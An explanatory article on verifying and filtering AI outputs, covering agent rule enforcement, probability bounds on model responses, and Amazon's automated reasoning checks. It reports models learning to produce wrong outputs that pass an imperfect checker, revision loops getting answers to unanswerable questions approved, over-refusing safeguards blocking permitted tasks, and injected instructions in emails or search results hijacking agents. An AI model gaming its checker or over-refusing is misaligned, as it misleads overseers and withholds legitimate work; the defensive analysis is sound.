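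*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of a robot that stays safe by doing nothing. Its shields also enforce *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually, such as a visit to a charging station. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, no single action breaks the rule, so the shield makes actions that lead towards the goal more likely instead of blocking others. An operator can strengthen this influence when the battery is low, or weaken it to let the robot concentrate on its main task. The shield can also adapt during operation if the rules change or some of the robot's actions stop working.

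### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Delaying a database call usually does no harm, so blocking one is often safe, but the rules still depend on the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop assistant that must identify a customer before opening an order and confirm that the order belongs to that customer. The paper's system, Agent-C, translates such rules and the history of calls into logic. Before each new call, a solver checks whether the history could still end in compliance with the rules. If it couldn't, the model has to propose another call. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message.

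On simulated retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. A sound filter should produce 100% compliance, so the share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative. That share also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, because the models often made a good call after a bad one was blocked.

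Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compared a similar system, ContrAgent, with less formal methods on customer-service tasks in seven fields:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure written in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
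| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model prevented most forbidden actions, but they also blocked much of the agent's legitimate work. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

Neither Agent-C nor ContrAgent can force an agent to act. Suppose a rule requires an agent that opens a file to close it later. Agent-C accepts the call that opens the file because a closing call could still follow, but the model may end the session without making one. Agent-C then records that the session ended in an error, and its proof of compliance doesn't cover that session. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties before the session closes and reports a failure if they remain undone. The water-tank shield avoids this problem because it can operate the valve itself.

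These systems also leave the agent's ordinary text unchecked. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid malicious instructions in emails or search results to take over an agent. ContrAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply.

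## Bounds computed on the model itself

A filter or a shield protects people only while it is running. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download them and run the model without either. A guarantee that still holds in that case has to be about the weights themselves. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its main reason for verifying a model before release. The developer of a closed model could also use such a guarantee to decide whether to deploy a new version.

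The strongest guarantee would be a proof that no input can make the model violate the specification. Such a proof is usually impossible for a language model that samples from its full distribution, because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability. It is more realistic to bound the probability of a violation.

### Proofs about small networks

For small neural networks, researchers can often prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. For example, they might prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a certain photo by at most 1/255 in each pixel value. Many verifiers calculate limits, layer by layer, on the values each part of the network can take. If every output within the final limits satisfies the property, the property holds for the whole range. If the limits are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into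 smaller cases and tries again.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which the networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. One network, with 275 parameters, comes from a task in which a controller is trained to steer a simulated drone and the verifiers must then prove that the controller stays stable throughout a region of states. Such a proof is about the weights and needs no filter, but it depends on a simplified model of the drone.

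These methods don't carry over directly to large language models. A verifier can treat a range of pixel values as one continuous region, but prompts are sequences of separate tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^51 prompts of ten tokens. Another approach is to limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that such limits become too loose over many layers and make the model less accurate. The older verifiers also analyse one pass through a network with a fixed output, whereas a language model runs once per token and draws each token at random. Size is another obstacle, since the competition's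 vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

### A tree of possible responses

BEAVER, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, computes bounds on P, the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes the checker. The bounds apply only to that prompt. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it works on models with published weights and on a developer's own model, but outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an interface that hides those probabilities.

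Suppose someone asks a model for Jane Okafor's private email address, and the checker rejects any response that contains it. A response's probability is again the product of its tokens' probabilities, including the token that ends it. If the model starts with "No" half the time and stops there 80% of those times, the complete response "No" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The possible responses form a tree that starts from an empty response and adds one token at each branch. BEAVER explores part of this tree and tracks the *frontier*, the set of points where its exploration currently ends. Each point is a finished response that passed, a finished response that failed, or an unresolved text. At every step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text. If it is unfinished, one run of the model (a *forward pass*) gives the probability of each possible next token. If it is finished, the checker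 judges it.

Here is an invented example, which treats the address as a single token:

| Step | Most probable unresolved text | Probability | Result | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty response | 1.00 | "No" 0.50, "Sorry" 0.25, the address 0.08, others 0.17 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No" | 0.50 | Stops 0.40, continues 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "No", finished | 0.40 | Passes | 0.40 to 1 |
| 4 | "Sorry" | 0.25 | Stops 0.22, continues 0.03 | 0.40 to 1 |
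| 5 | "Sorry", finished | 0.22 | Passes | 0.62 to 1 |
| 6 | The address | 0.08 | Stops 0.05, continues 0.03 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 7 | The address, finished | 0.05 | Fails | 0.62 to 0.95 |

The "others" and the continuations are many small branches, each with a probability below 0.04. Together they leave 0.33 unresolved.

The bounds follow from the fact that the probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. Let c be the total probability of responses confirmed compliant, v the total confirmed in violation, and u the unresolved remainder, so that c + v + u = 1. If every unresolved response turned out to fail, P would be c. If every one passed, P would be c + u, which equals 1 − v. Therefore

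c ≤ P ≤ 1 − v.

In the example, c is 0.62 and v is 0.05, so P lies between 0.62 and 0.95.

Expanding a text only divides its probability among its continuations, so it doesn't change either bound. A verdict from the checker raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. The developer can therefore stop at any step and still have valid bounds. Unlike the zero-failure bound from testing, these bounds don't have a 5% chance of being wrong. The developer can also use them to judge how well a filter would do on this prompt. With a pass rate of at least 0.62, the chance that ten draws all fail is at most 0.38^10, or about 0.006%.

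Some checkers can reject a text before it is finished. Every continuation of Okafor's address contains the address, so BEAVER could mark the whole 0.08 branch as a violation in step 6. That would avoid a forward pass and lower the upper bound to 0.92.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER's strategy of expanding the most probable text first needs the fewest expansions to resolve every text whose probability is above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001. Any method of this kind must expand every unfinished text above the tolerance. BEAVER expands only those, because a text is never more probable than its own beginning.

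### Results for five open models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- **Privacy:** the model continues a list of names and email addresses from the company Enron's published emails. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses.
- **Code:** the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line labelled insecure. A response fails if it matches a known insecure pattern.
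- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence. A response fails if a trained classifier gives any part of it, read from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Each of the 300 prompts per task included adversarial instructions, such as an order not to redact email addresses. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if its pass rate is below 90% and "safe" if it is at least 90%. The prompt stays open if the bounds allow both. Added up over the five models, the results were:

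| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

A model's results on one task did not reliably predict its results on another. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, 54 of 300, but 103 for code. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity and 3.5 seconds for privacy, with 32 prompts running at once.

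The researchers compared BEAVER with a sampling method that also gives sound bounds, by drawing complete responses and adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many with about two-thirds of the passes. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

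Sampling is less efficient because it generates every response in full, and a repeated response does not tighten the bound. Early checking probably also contributed to the large gap on toxicity. BEAVER could reject a whole branch at its first toxic words, while the sampling method subtracted only the probability of the one response it had drawn.

A developer who can accept a small chance of error can take the simpler approach of sampling responses and counting failures. If 14 of 20 responses are toxic, the failure rate is at least 46% with 95% confidence. With responses of up to 32 tokens, this takes at most 640 forward passes, close to the 595 that BEAVER averaged on toxicity for Gemma-3-12B. That model failed at least 68% of the time on average. For prompts that fail this often, sampling would also have revealed the problem, so the benefit of BEAVER is the certainty of its bound.

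Even that certainty depends on the computer's arithmetic. The software that ran the models gave slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, and two runs with the same settings put three to six of 300 prompts in different categories. Verifiers of small networks have a similar problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many of these verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounding, so a proof may not match the network's behavior when an output is very close to the limit.

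### Why safety is harder to certify

Across all three tasks, BEAVER certified 2,329 prompts as risky and 1,073 as safe, and left 1,098 undecided. The adversarial instructions explain part of the difference, since many of these prompts do produce violations. But risk is also easier to certify, because BEAVER can call a prompt risky once it has confirmed violations with a total probability just over 10%, whereas it must confirm 90% of the probability as compliant to call a prompt safe.

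Refusals show how hard the second task can be. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, yet BEAVER certified only one of the answers as safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and most were too improbable for BEAVER to expand.

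Longer responses make this worse. Suppose a model's most probable next token always has a probability of 90%. The most probable 32-token response then has a probability of about 3%, and any response of 66 tokens or more has a probability below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would confirm none of these longer responses as compliant, so the lower bound would stay at zero if the model always wrote that much. BEAVER could still confirm violations that appear early. The tests avoided most of this problem by cutting responses off at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, so a "safe" verdict on code doesn't cover insecure lines after the 32nd token.

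Certifying more prompts takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of prompts certified safe from 24 to 93 and the number certified risky from 100 to 108. The average number of forward passes per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126.

A "safe" prompt may still produce a violation one time in ten, and BEAVER would often be unable to certify a stricter threshold at these settings. To save time, it follows at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and leaves the rest unresolved. On average, it dropped 2.4% of the probability for code and 1.8% for toxicity, so it could rarely have certified a 99% pass rate on prompts that lost that much.

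Nazeri and colleagues' method searches the same kind of tree for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the probability of harm but no useful upper bound, so the method can't certify safety. Its strength is finding rare failures. In some tests, it proved that harmful responses were possible, with lower bounds below one in a million, when the same amount of sampling had found none.

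Certifying compliance is much easier for a small model that nearly always gives the same answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applied similar bounds to a tiny language model that plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan had to shape the part, then refine it, then finish its surface. There are only 7,840 possible parts, so the researchers could check every part they had held out from training. For a version trained on half of all parts, they certified at least a 90% probability of a correctly ordered plan for each of the 2,744 test parts. An earlier version, trained on 15% of all parts, also scored 100% on ordinary test accuracy, which considered only the model's most probable plan, but only 58% of its test parts reached the 90% bound.

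### From one prompt to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues combined BEAVER with random sampling to draw conclusions about many prompts. For the privacy task, they built 10,000 combinations of a request and an adversarial context, drew 300 at random and verified each one. Depending on the model, between 145 and 162 were risky, meaning that the model leaks an address more than 10% of the time. The smallest count implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the 10,000 combinations are risky for that model. The true share may be higher, because the calculation counts open prompts as not risky.

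The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, but its results support it only for privacy. The corresponding figures for the least risky models are 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

Sampling the prompts introduces a chance of error, even though the bounds for each prompt have none. The developer could avoid this here by verifying all 10,000 prompts, which would take just over an hour at the reported 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt and give an exact count of those that BEAVER certifies as risky. A claim about all the prompts that real users will write would still need a sample, because nobody can list them all.

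### Changing the settings or the weights

The bounds also depend on how the system turns probabilities into text. Raising the *temperature* setting makes improbable tokens more likely, and lowering it makes them less likely. BEAVER certified 144 of Qwen3-4B's 300 toxicity prompts as safe at a temperature of 1, and 269 when the model always chose its most probable token. Spieker and colleagues found that their better-trained planning models kept their certified ordering up to a temperature of 1 but lost much of it at 1.3.

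A certificate of safety covers only the original weights, prompt and settings. It offers little protection against a person who wants violations, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose the temperature, write new prompts or fine-tune the model. A certificate of risk is more durable, because anyone can recreate the conditions in which the published model fails. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish with each model a certified rate of risky prompts, which adopters could recompute for the prompts they expect to serve.

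### Certifying a model after training on checker reward

BEAVER can verify a model regardless of how it was trained, but Wadhwa and colleagues did not compare models before and after training on the checker's verdict. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certify models trained this way in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their certificate is a lower bound on the average reward over all prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

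A high score on the training prompts is normally weak evidence, because the model may have adapted to those particular prompts. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much information training added to the model. An update that takes only a few bits to describe can't have memorised many answers. Let C be the number of bits needed to describe the change in the weights, m the number of training prompts and δ the chance that the bound is wrong. For a reward between 0 and 1, and with many responses sampled per prompt, the bound is approximately

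average reward ≥ training score − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

With 10,000 prompts, a 100-bit update and δ = 5%, the formula subtracts about 0.06 from the training score. With a 10-million-bit update, it subtracts more than 18 from a score that can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless.

The researchers therefore had to compress the update drastically. They trained a teacher model with ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained a second model to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case only one, and rounded the result. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The certified accuracy was 9% to 51% above that of the original models and within 6% to 11% of the compressed models' measured accuracy.

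This bound lets a developer reuse the training prompts as evidence, which the zero-failure bound doesn't allow. A developer with enough fresh test prompts wouldn't need to compress the update, because the penalty for its size disappears when the model wasn't trained on the test prompts. Both bounds apply to an average over prompts and don't certify any single output.

A checker that is itself a trained model can have a certificate of the same kind. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives such bounds for language models that judge whether other models' responses are safe. The bounds can cover jailbreak attempts if the sample includes them. The developer must recompute the bounds after any change to the model being judged, its decoding settings or the distribution of prompts.

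## Cost, coverage and fallback across the cases

BEAVER bounds how often a model passes a check on one prompt but never blocks a response. In the other six cases, a rejection blocks that output, so the system needs a fallback.

| Case | Object of the check | Time of the check | What an acceptance certifies | After a rejection | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | An answer and its coefficients | After generation, even years later | The answer is the GCD | Sample again or try another model | Answers that nobody runs through the checker |
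| Text with a hard constraint | The whole text, or each token under masking | Before release, or during generation | The text meets the constraint | Draw another text, or pick another token | Truth, quality and the values in data fields |
| Unit tests | A program's results on chosen inputs | Before release | Right results on those inputs | Draw another program | All other inputs |
| Dafny and Nagini | A program, its proof and its specification | Before release | The program meets the specification on every permitted input | Revise it using the verifier's errors | Whether the specification asks for the right thing |
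| Lean | Every step of a formal proof | Any time after writing | The formal statement is a theorem | Repair the proof or leave the theorem unproved | Whether the statement means what people think, and any written argument |
| Shield | Each action | Before the action takes effect | The agent can still keep the safety rule, if the model of the environment is right | Substitute a safe action | Progress towards the goal |
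| BEAVER | A model's response probabilities for one prompt | Before the model's release | The pass rate is above a stated bound | Retrain the model, add a filter or withhold the model | Each individual response, other prompts and other settings |

The time available for checking varies widely. A shield has to decide immediately, and a bad decision can leave no safe action later, while a Lean proof can be checked at any time. The gaps in the last column also differ in kind. A developer with more computing power can run more unit tests to leave fewer inputs untested, but someone has to read a Dafny specification or a Lean statement to find out whether it captures what people meant.

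### When training repays its cost

A developer pays for training once and for filtering on every request. Suppose the filter will run either way, and the developer is deciding whether to train the model first. Let c be the cost of one draw and its check. A model with pass rate p needs 1/p draws on average, so each request costs c/p. If training costs C and raises the pass rate from p0 to p1, it saves c(1/p0 − 1/p1) per request. It has therefore repaid itself after

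C / (c(1/p0 − 1/p1))

requests. For example, let training cost $100,000 and raise the pass rate from 5% to 80%, and let each draw with its check cost one cent. The average number of draws falls from 20 to 1.25, which saves about 19 cents per request, and training repays itself after about 533,000 requests. If the model had started at 50%, training would save only three-quarters of a cent per request and would need more than 13 million.

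The experiments by Kim and colleagues allow a similar calculation with measured pass rates. Training for the word "amazing" used 800,000 sampled texts. It reduced the filter's draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4, so it saved as many samples as it had used after about 1,850 accepted texts. Training for happy endings used 1.5 million samples and reached that point after about 7,600 accepted texts. Neither calculation includes the computation needed to update the model's parameters.

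The formula assumes the system keeps drawing until an output passes. With a limit of ten draws, the untrained model in the first example uses about eight draws per request and still leaves 60% of requests unanswered. The price of the fallback can easily matter more than the price of the draws. If we count only the draws, training now takes almost 1.5 million requests to pay for itself, but if every unanswered request goes to a person at a cost of $5, it takes only about 33,000.

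A single average pass rate is misleading here too. Suppose half of all requests pass 9% of the time and the other half 1%, for the same 5% average. The filter then needs about 56 draws per request on average, rather than the 20 it would need if every request passed 5% of the time. If training makes the easier half pass every time and does nothing for the harder half, the average pass rate rises to 50.5%, and the formula predicts a saving of 18 draws per request. The real saving is five, so it takes over three times as many requests to save the compute used in training.

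As an example of realistic costs, Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock* page lists reinforcement fine-tuning of Qwen3 32B, an open model, at $80 an hour. The tuned model costs $0.20 per million tokens it reads and $0.78 per million it writes. A formal check of the kind described below costs $0.17 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. Processing a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer would then cost about $0.00036, and checking two text units would cost $0.00034. If each request is retried until an answer passes, ten hours of training that raised the pass rate from 5% to 80% would repay its $800 after about 61,000 requests.

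A tuned model can cost more to run, though. AWS charges about a fifth less for the untuned Qwen3 32B in Sydney than for the tuned version in the United States. If training raises a pass rate from 80% to 90%, the filter needs 11% fewer draws. But if each draw costs a quarter more, training never pays for itself.

Buying a stronger model is another way to raise the pass rate. Ma and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on their code-generation tasks without extra training. It verified 97.6% of the DafnyBench programs, compared with 93.5% for the model they had trained. On SWE-Proof, Opus 4.7 scored 97.3% and the trained model 100%. With pass rates this high, the number of draws hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether the stronger model's higher running costs would exceed the cost of training the smaller one.

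Checking can account for almost none of c or almost all of it. Searching a text for "amazing" or testing a GCD takes far less compute than running the model. At AWS's prices, checking accounts for about half of c. In the environment that Ma and colleagues built, verification made up most of it. Nagini is slow to start, so they kept it running between calls, which cut the delay per call roughly tenfold. They also reused stored verdicts for identical programs and ran the verifier while the model processed other tasks, so verification barely slowed training.

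A user waiting for one answer can't benefit from that kind of overlap. When checking takes most of the time, training still helps by reducing the number of rejected outputs, but every released output needs at least one check.

A developer may have to retrain a model when the rules change. If an airline changes its refund rules, for example, a filter needs only the new rules, but a model trained on the old ones will keep producing answers that used to pass.

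### Why requests go unanswered

Some requests have no specification. If the conference organiser asks for a "lively" programme, no script can check it, so there is no verdict to train on either. Language models can help people write specifications, so *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic, could let checkers handle more requests. *Position* (2026), which argues that certified correctness needs symbolic checkers, supports this but argues that the final checker must be sound. According to *Position*, even strong trained judges accept too many wrong outputs to keep violations below 1%.

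Other requests fail because the checker can't decide in time. Training can reduce these failures, since the model can learn to write outputs that are easier to check. Ma and colleagues treated a verifier's timeout as a failed verification, so their reward favoured programs that the verifier could check quickly. A developer can also allow more time, as the reviewers of the Riemann proof did when they raised lean4lean's step limit. But if the rules themselves involve difficult arithmetic, such as exponents, rewording the answer won't make the check easy.

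The remaining failures are requests that the model can't solve within its budget. Training mainly targets these, and it works best when the model already succeeds occasionally. Sometimes the model comes close to a solution. The mid-sized models that Ma and colleagues trained often wrote correct invariants but ran out of turns before finishing the proof, so more turns might have helped as much as more training.

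A developer should record which of these causes left each request unanswered. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests the system answers 400, while 300 have no specification, the checker fails on 100 and the model fails on 200. Training that fixed all 200 model failures would raise coverage to 60%. Fixing the 100 checker failures as well would raise it to 70%, and no training on that checker could raise it further, because the remaining 300 requests have no specification to check against.

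### What to do when no output passes

Refusing takes little compute and preserves the filter's guarantee, as long as the refusal is a fixed message. A refusal written by the model would be another unchecked output. The fixed message can be "The system found no valid timetable" but not "No valid timetable exists", because ten failed draws don't prove that.

When an output fails the check, the system can return the checker's diagnostics to the model and request a revision. This works well when the model can use the diagnostics. Ma and colleagues' trained model repaired most of its failed programs, while Tan's rarely did. The system needs a limit on retries and a fallback for when the last one fails.

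A person can handle requests that have no specification or that need more information from the user. But people are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. The filter's guarantee covers a person's answer only if that answer also goes through the checker.

Sometimes a simpler method can serve as the fallback when the checker rejects an output. The Euclidean algorithm always works for GCDs, and a drone can hover while its battery lasts. A plain scheduling program might produce a timetable with long gaps, but if it always meets the specification, every solvable request gets a valid answer. The developer can prove in advance that the simpler method meets the specification or run its output through the same checker.

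A developer who releases the best failed attempt instead, perhaps chosen by the checker's partial scores, can no longer claim that every released output passed. In the earlier timetable example, the 11% of requests that used up all ten draws would each get a failed timetable, with no warning to the user. A high partial score is weak evidence that an output is correct, since one of the programs in Ma and colleagues' logs had a perfect obligation ratio and the wrong algorithm.

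If failed attempts are returned with a warning, a narrower guarantee remains, that every output without a warning passed the check. This holds only as long as the warning stays attached. A user may copy the answer into an email without it, or another program may read the answer and ignore the warning.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the general release of a commercial service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. The company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models translate it into logical rules that people can inspect and correct.

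AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Several language models independently translate this exchange into two facts (full-time, 18 months' service) and a claim (eligible). An SMT solver, the kind of automatic prover that Dafny uses, then tests whether the facts and the rules prove the claim.

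The service can return seven verdicts. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends an action for each:

| Verdict | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and facts prove the translated claims | Release the answer |
| INVALID | The rules contradict the claims | Rewrite the answer and check again; block it if rewriting keeps failing |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims hold in some circumstances but not in others | Add the missing conditions or ask the user about them |
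| IMPOSSIBLE | The facts contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Ask the user to clarify, and review the rules if the problem persists |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree | Ask the user to clarify |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text exceeds the limits for analysis | Split it into smaller parts or return a fallback message |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Nothing in the text matches the policy's vocabulary | Release the answer without this check, or use other filters |

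The service only reports a verdict, and the customer's application has to block the output, so any guarantee to users also depends on that application's code. With some ways of calling the service, if a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, the request still succeeds without an error, and the only sign that no check took place is a usage counter that reads zero.

The documentation also describes a rewriting loop, usually limited to two to five rounds. Its flow chart ends by returning the best response with a warning, the weaker kind of fallback described above. The accompanying advice also allows a default message, which developers should choose if they want to claim that every released answer passed.

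A VALID verdict may cover only part of an answer. If an answer contains one claim that the rules prove and another that doesn't fit the policy's vocabulary, the sample code in AWS's guide labels the whole answer VALID. AWS advises developers to treat untranslated text as a warning sign, but the application has to look for it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service doesn't protect against malicious instructions hidden in the text and can't check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it.

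The guarantee depends on an accurate translation. AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but acknowledges that the translation may contain errors. Suppose the employee had written "I've been here for 18 months, the first ten as a contractor", and the policy counts only months as an employee. If the models record 18 months, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong number and find the employee eligible. Comparing several translations catches many such errors, but not those that all the models make.

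An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, measured how often this happens. They tested the service three times on each of 563 questions and answers about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. It approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly. The paper reports 99.4% "soundness" because those ten wrong approvals were 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions. Soundness means something different for a formal checker, and a service that approved nothing would score 100% on the paper's measure.

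The share of approvals that were wrong, 5.6%, matters more to a user who sees an approved answer. As with unit tests, this share also depends on the model that writes the answers. Two-thirds of the test answers were correct. If only half had been, the same error rates would have made about 11% of approvals wrong.

The service approved 14.9% of the correct answers, so about 850 of every 1,000 correct answers would need revision or human review. An and colleagues defend this as the right trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. When a panel of three language models judged the answers directly, it approved 32.4% of the correct ones, and 7.6% of its approvals were wrong.

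AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". That figure is presumably closer to the paper's "soundness", because the service's ordinary accuracy in judging whether an answer was valid was only 42.4% on this benchmark.

After people spent several hours improving the rules for an airline's refund policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero. But they had seen some of the tests, and only 18 of the test answers were wrong, so the checker could still approve as many as 15% of wrong answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced tools that reduce this manual work.

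Retrying with diagnostics also raises coverage. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. How often revision works depends on the verdict. Within five rounds, a language model turned 83% of INVALID answers and 69% of SATISFIABLE answers into VALID ones, but only 25% of ambiguous answers and none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones. An application could therefore send IMPOSSIBLE cases straight to the user or to staff. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so five rounds could keep a customer waiting for over a minute.

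### Training and filtering with one checker

The obvious design is to train the model to pass the checker more often, then filter its outputs so that each one released has a certificate. Kim and colleagues' GUARD works this way, balancing speed against distortion. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) does the same for translation between English and temporal logic, using verification results as the reward during training and as a filter in use.

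If the checker is sound, training on its verdict doesn't weaken it as a filter. No output that breaks the specification can pass, so training can't teach the model to produce one that does. A weak specification is still a danger, as with Tan's cowbell program.

An imperfect checker causes the same problem even when the specification is right, because the filter can't catch the wrong outputs that the model has learned to get past it. Suppose that after training, 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the checker, and 20% fail. The filter releases 80% of the outputs, and a quarter of those are wrong.

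If the developer filters with a different checker that catches nine in ten of those deceptive outputs and accepts all the correct ones, the pass rate falls to 62%, and about 3% of released outputs are wrong. The system needs 1.6 draws per request instead of 1.25, a modest increase. The developer can also tell from the drop from 80% to 62% that the model has learned to exploit the first checker.

Revising answers with a checker's feedback creates similar pressure, even though the model's parameters don't change. An and colleagues let a language model revise its answers for up to ten rounds, using feedback from one of five checking methods. The test set included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source document. Amazon's service eventually approved an answer to one of these questions, the panel of three language models approved answers to nine, and each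 of the other three methods approved answers to all 14.

A second checker keeps its value only if it stays out of training entirely. If the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model, or sends its error reports back for revision, those choices and revisions start to favor outputs that this checker wrongly accepts too.
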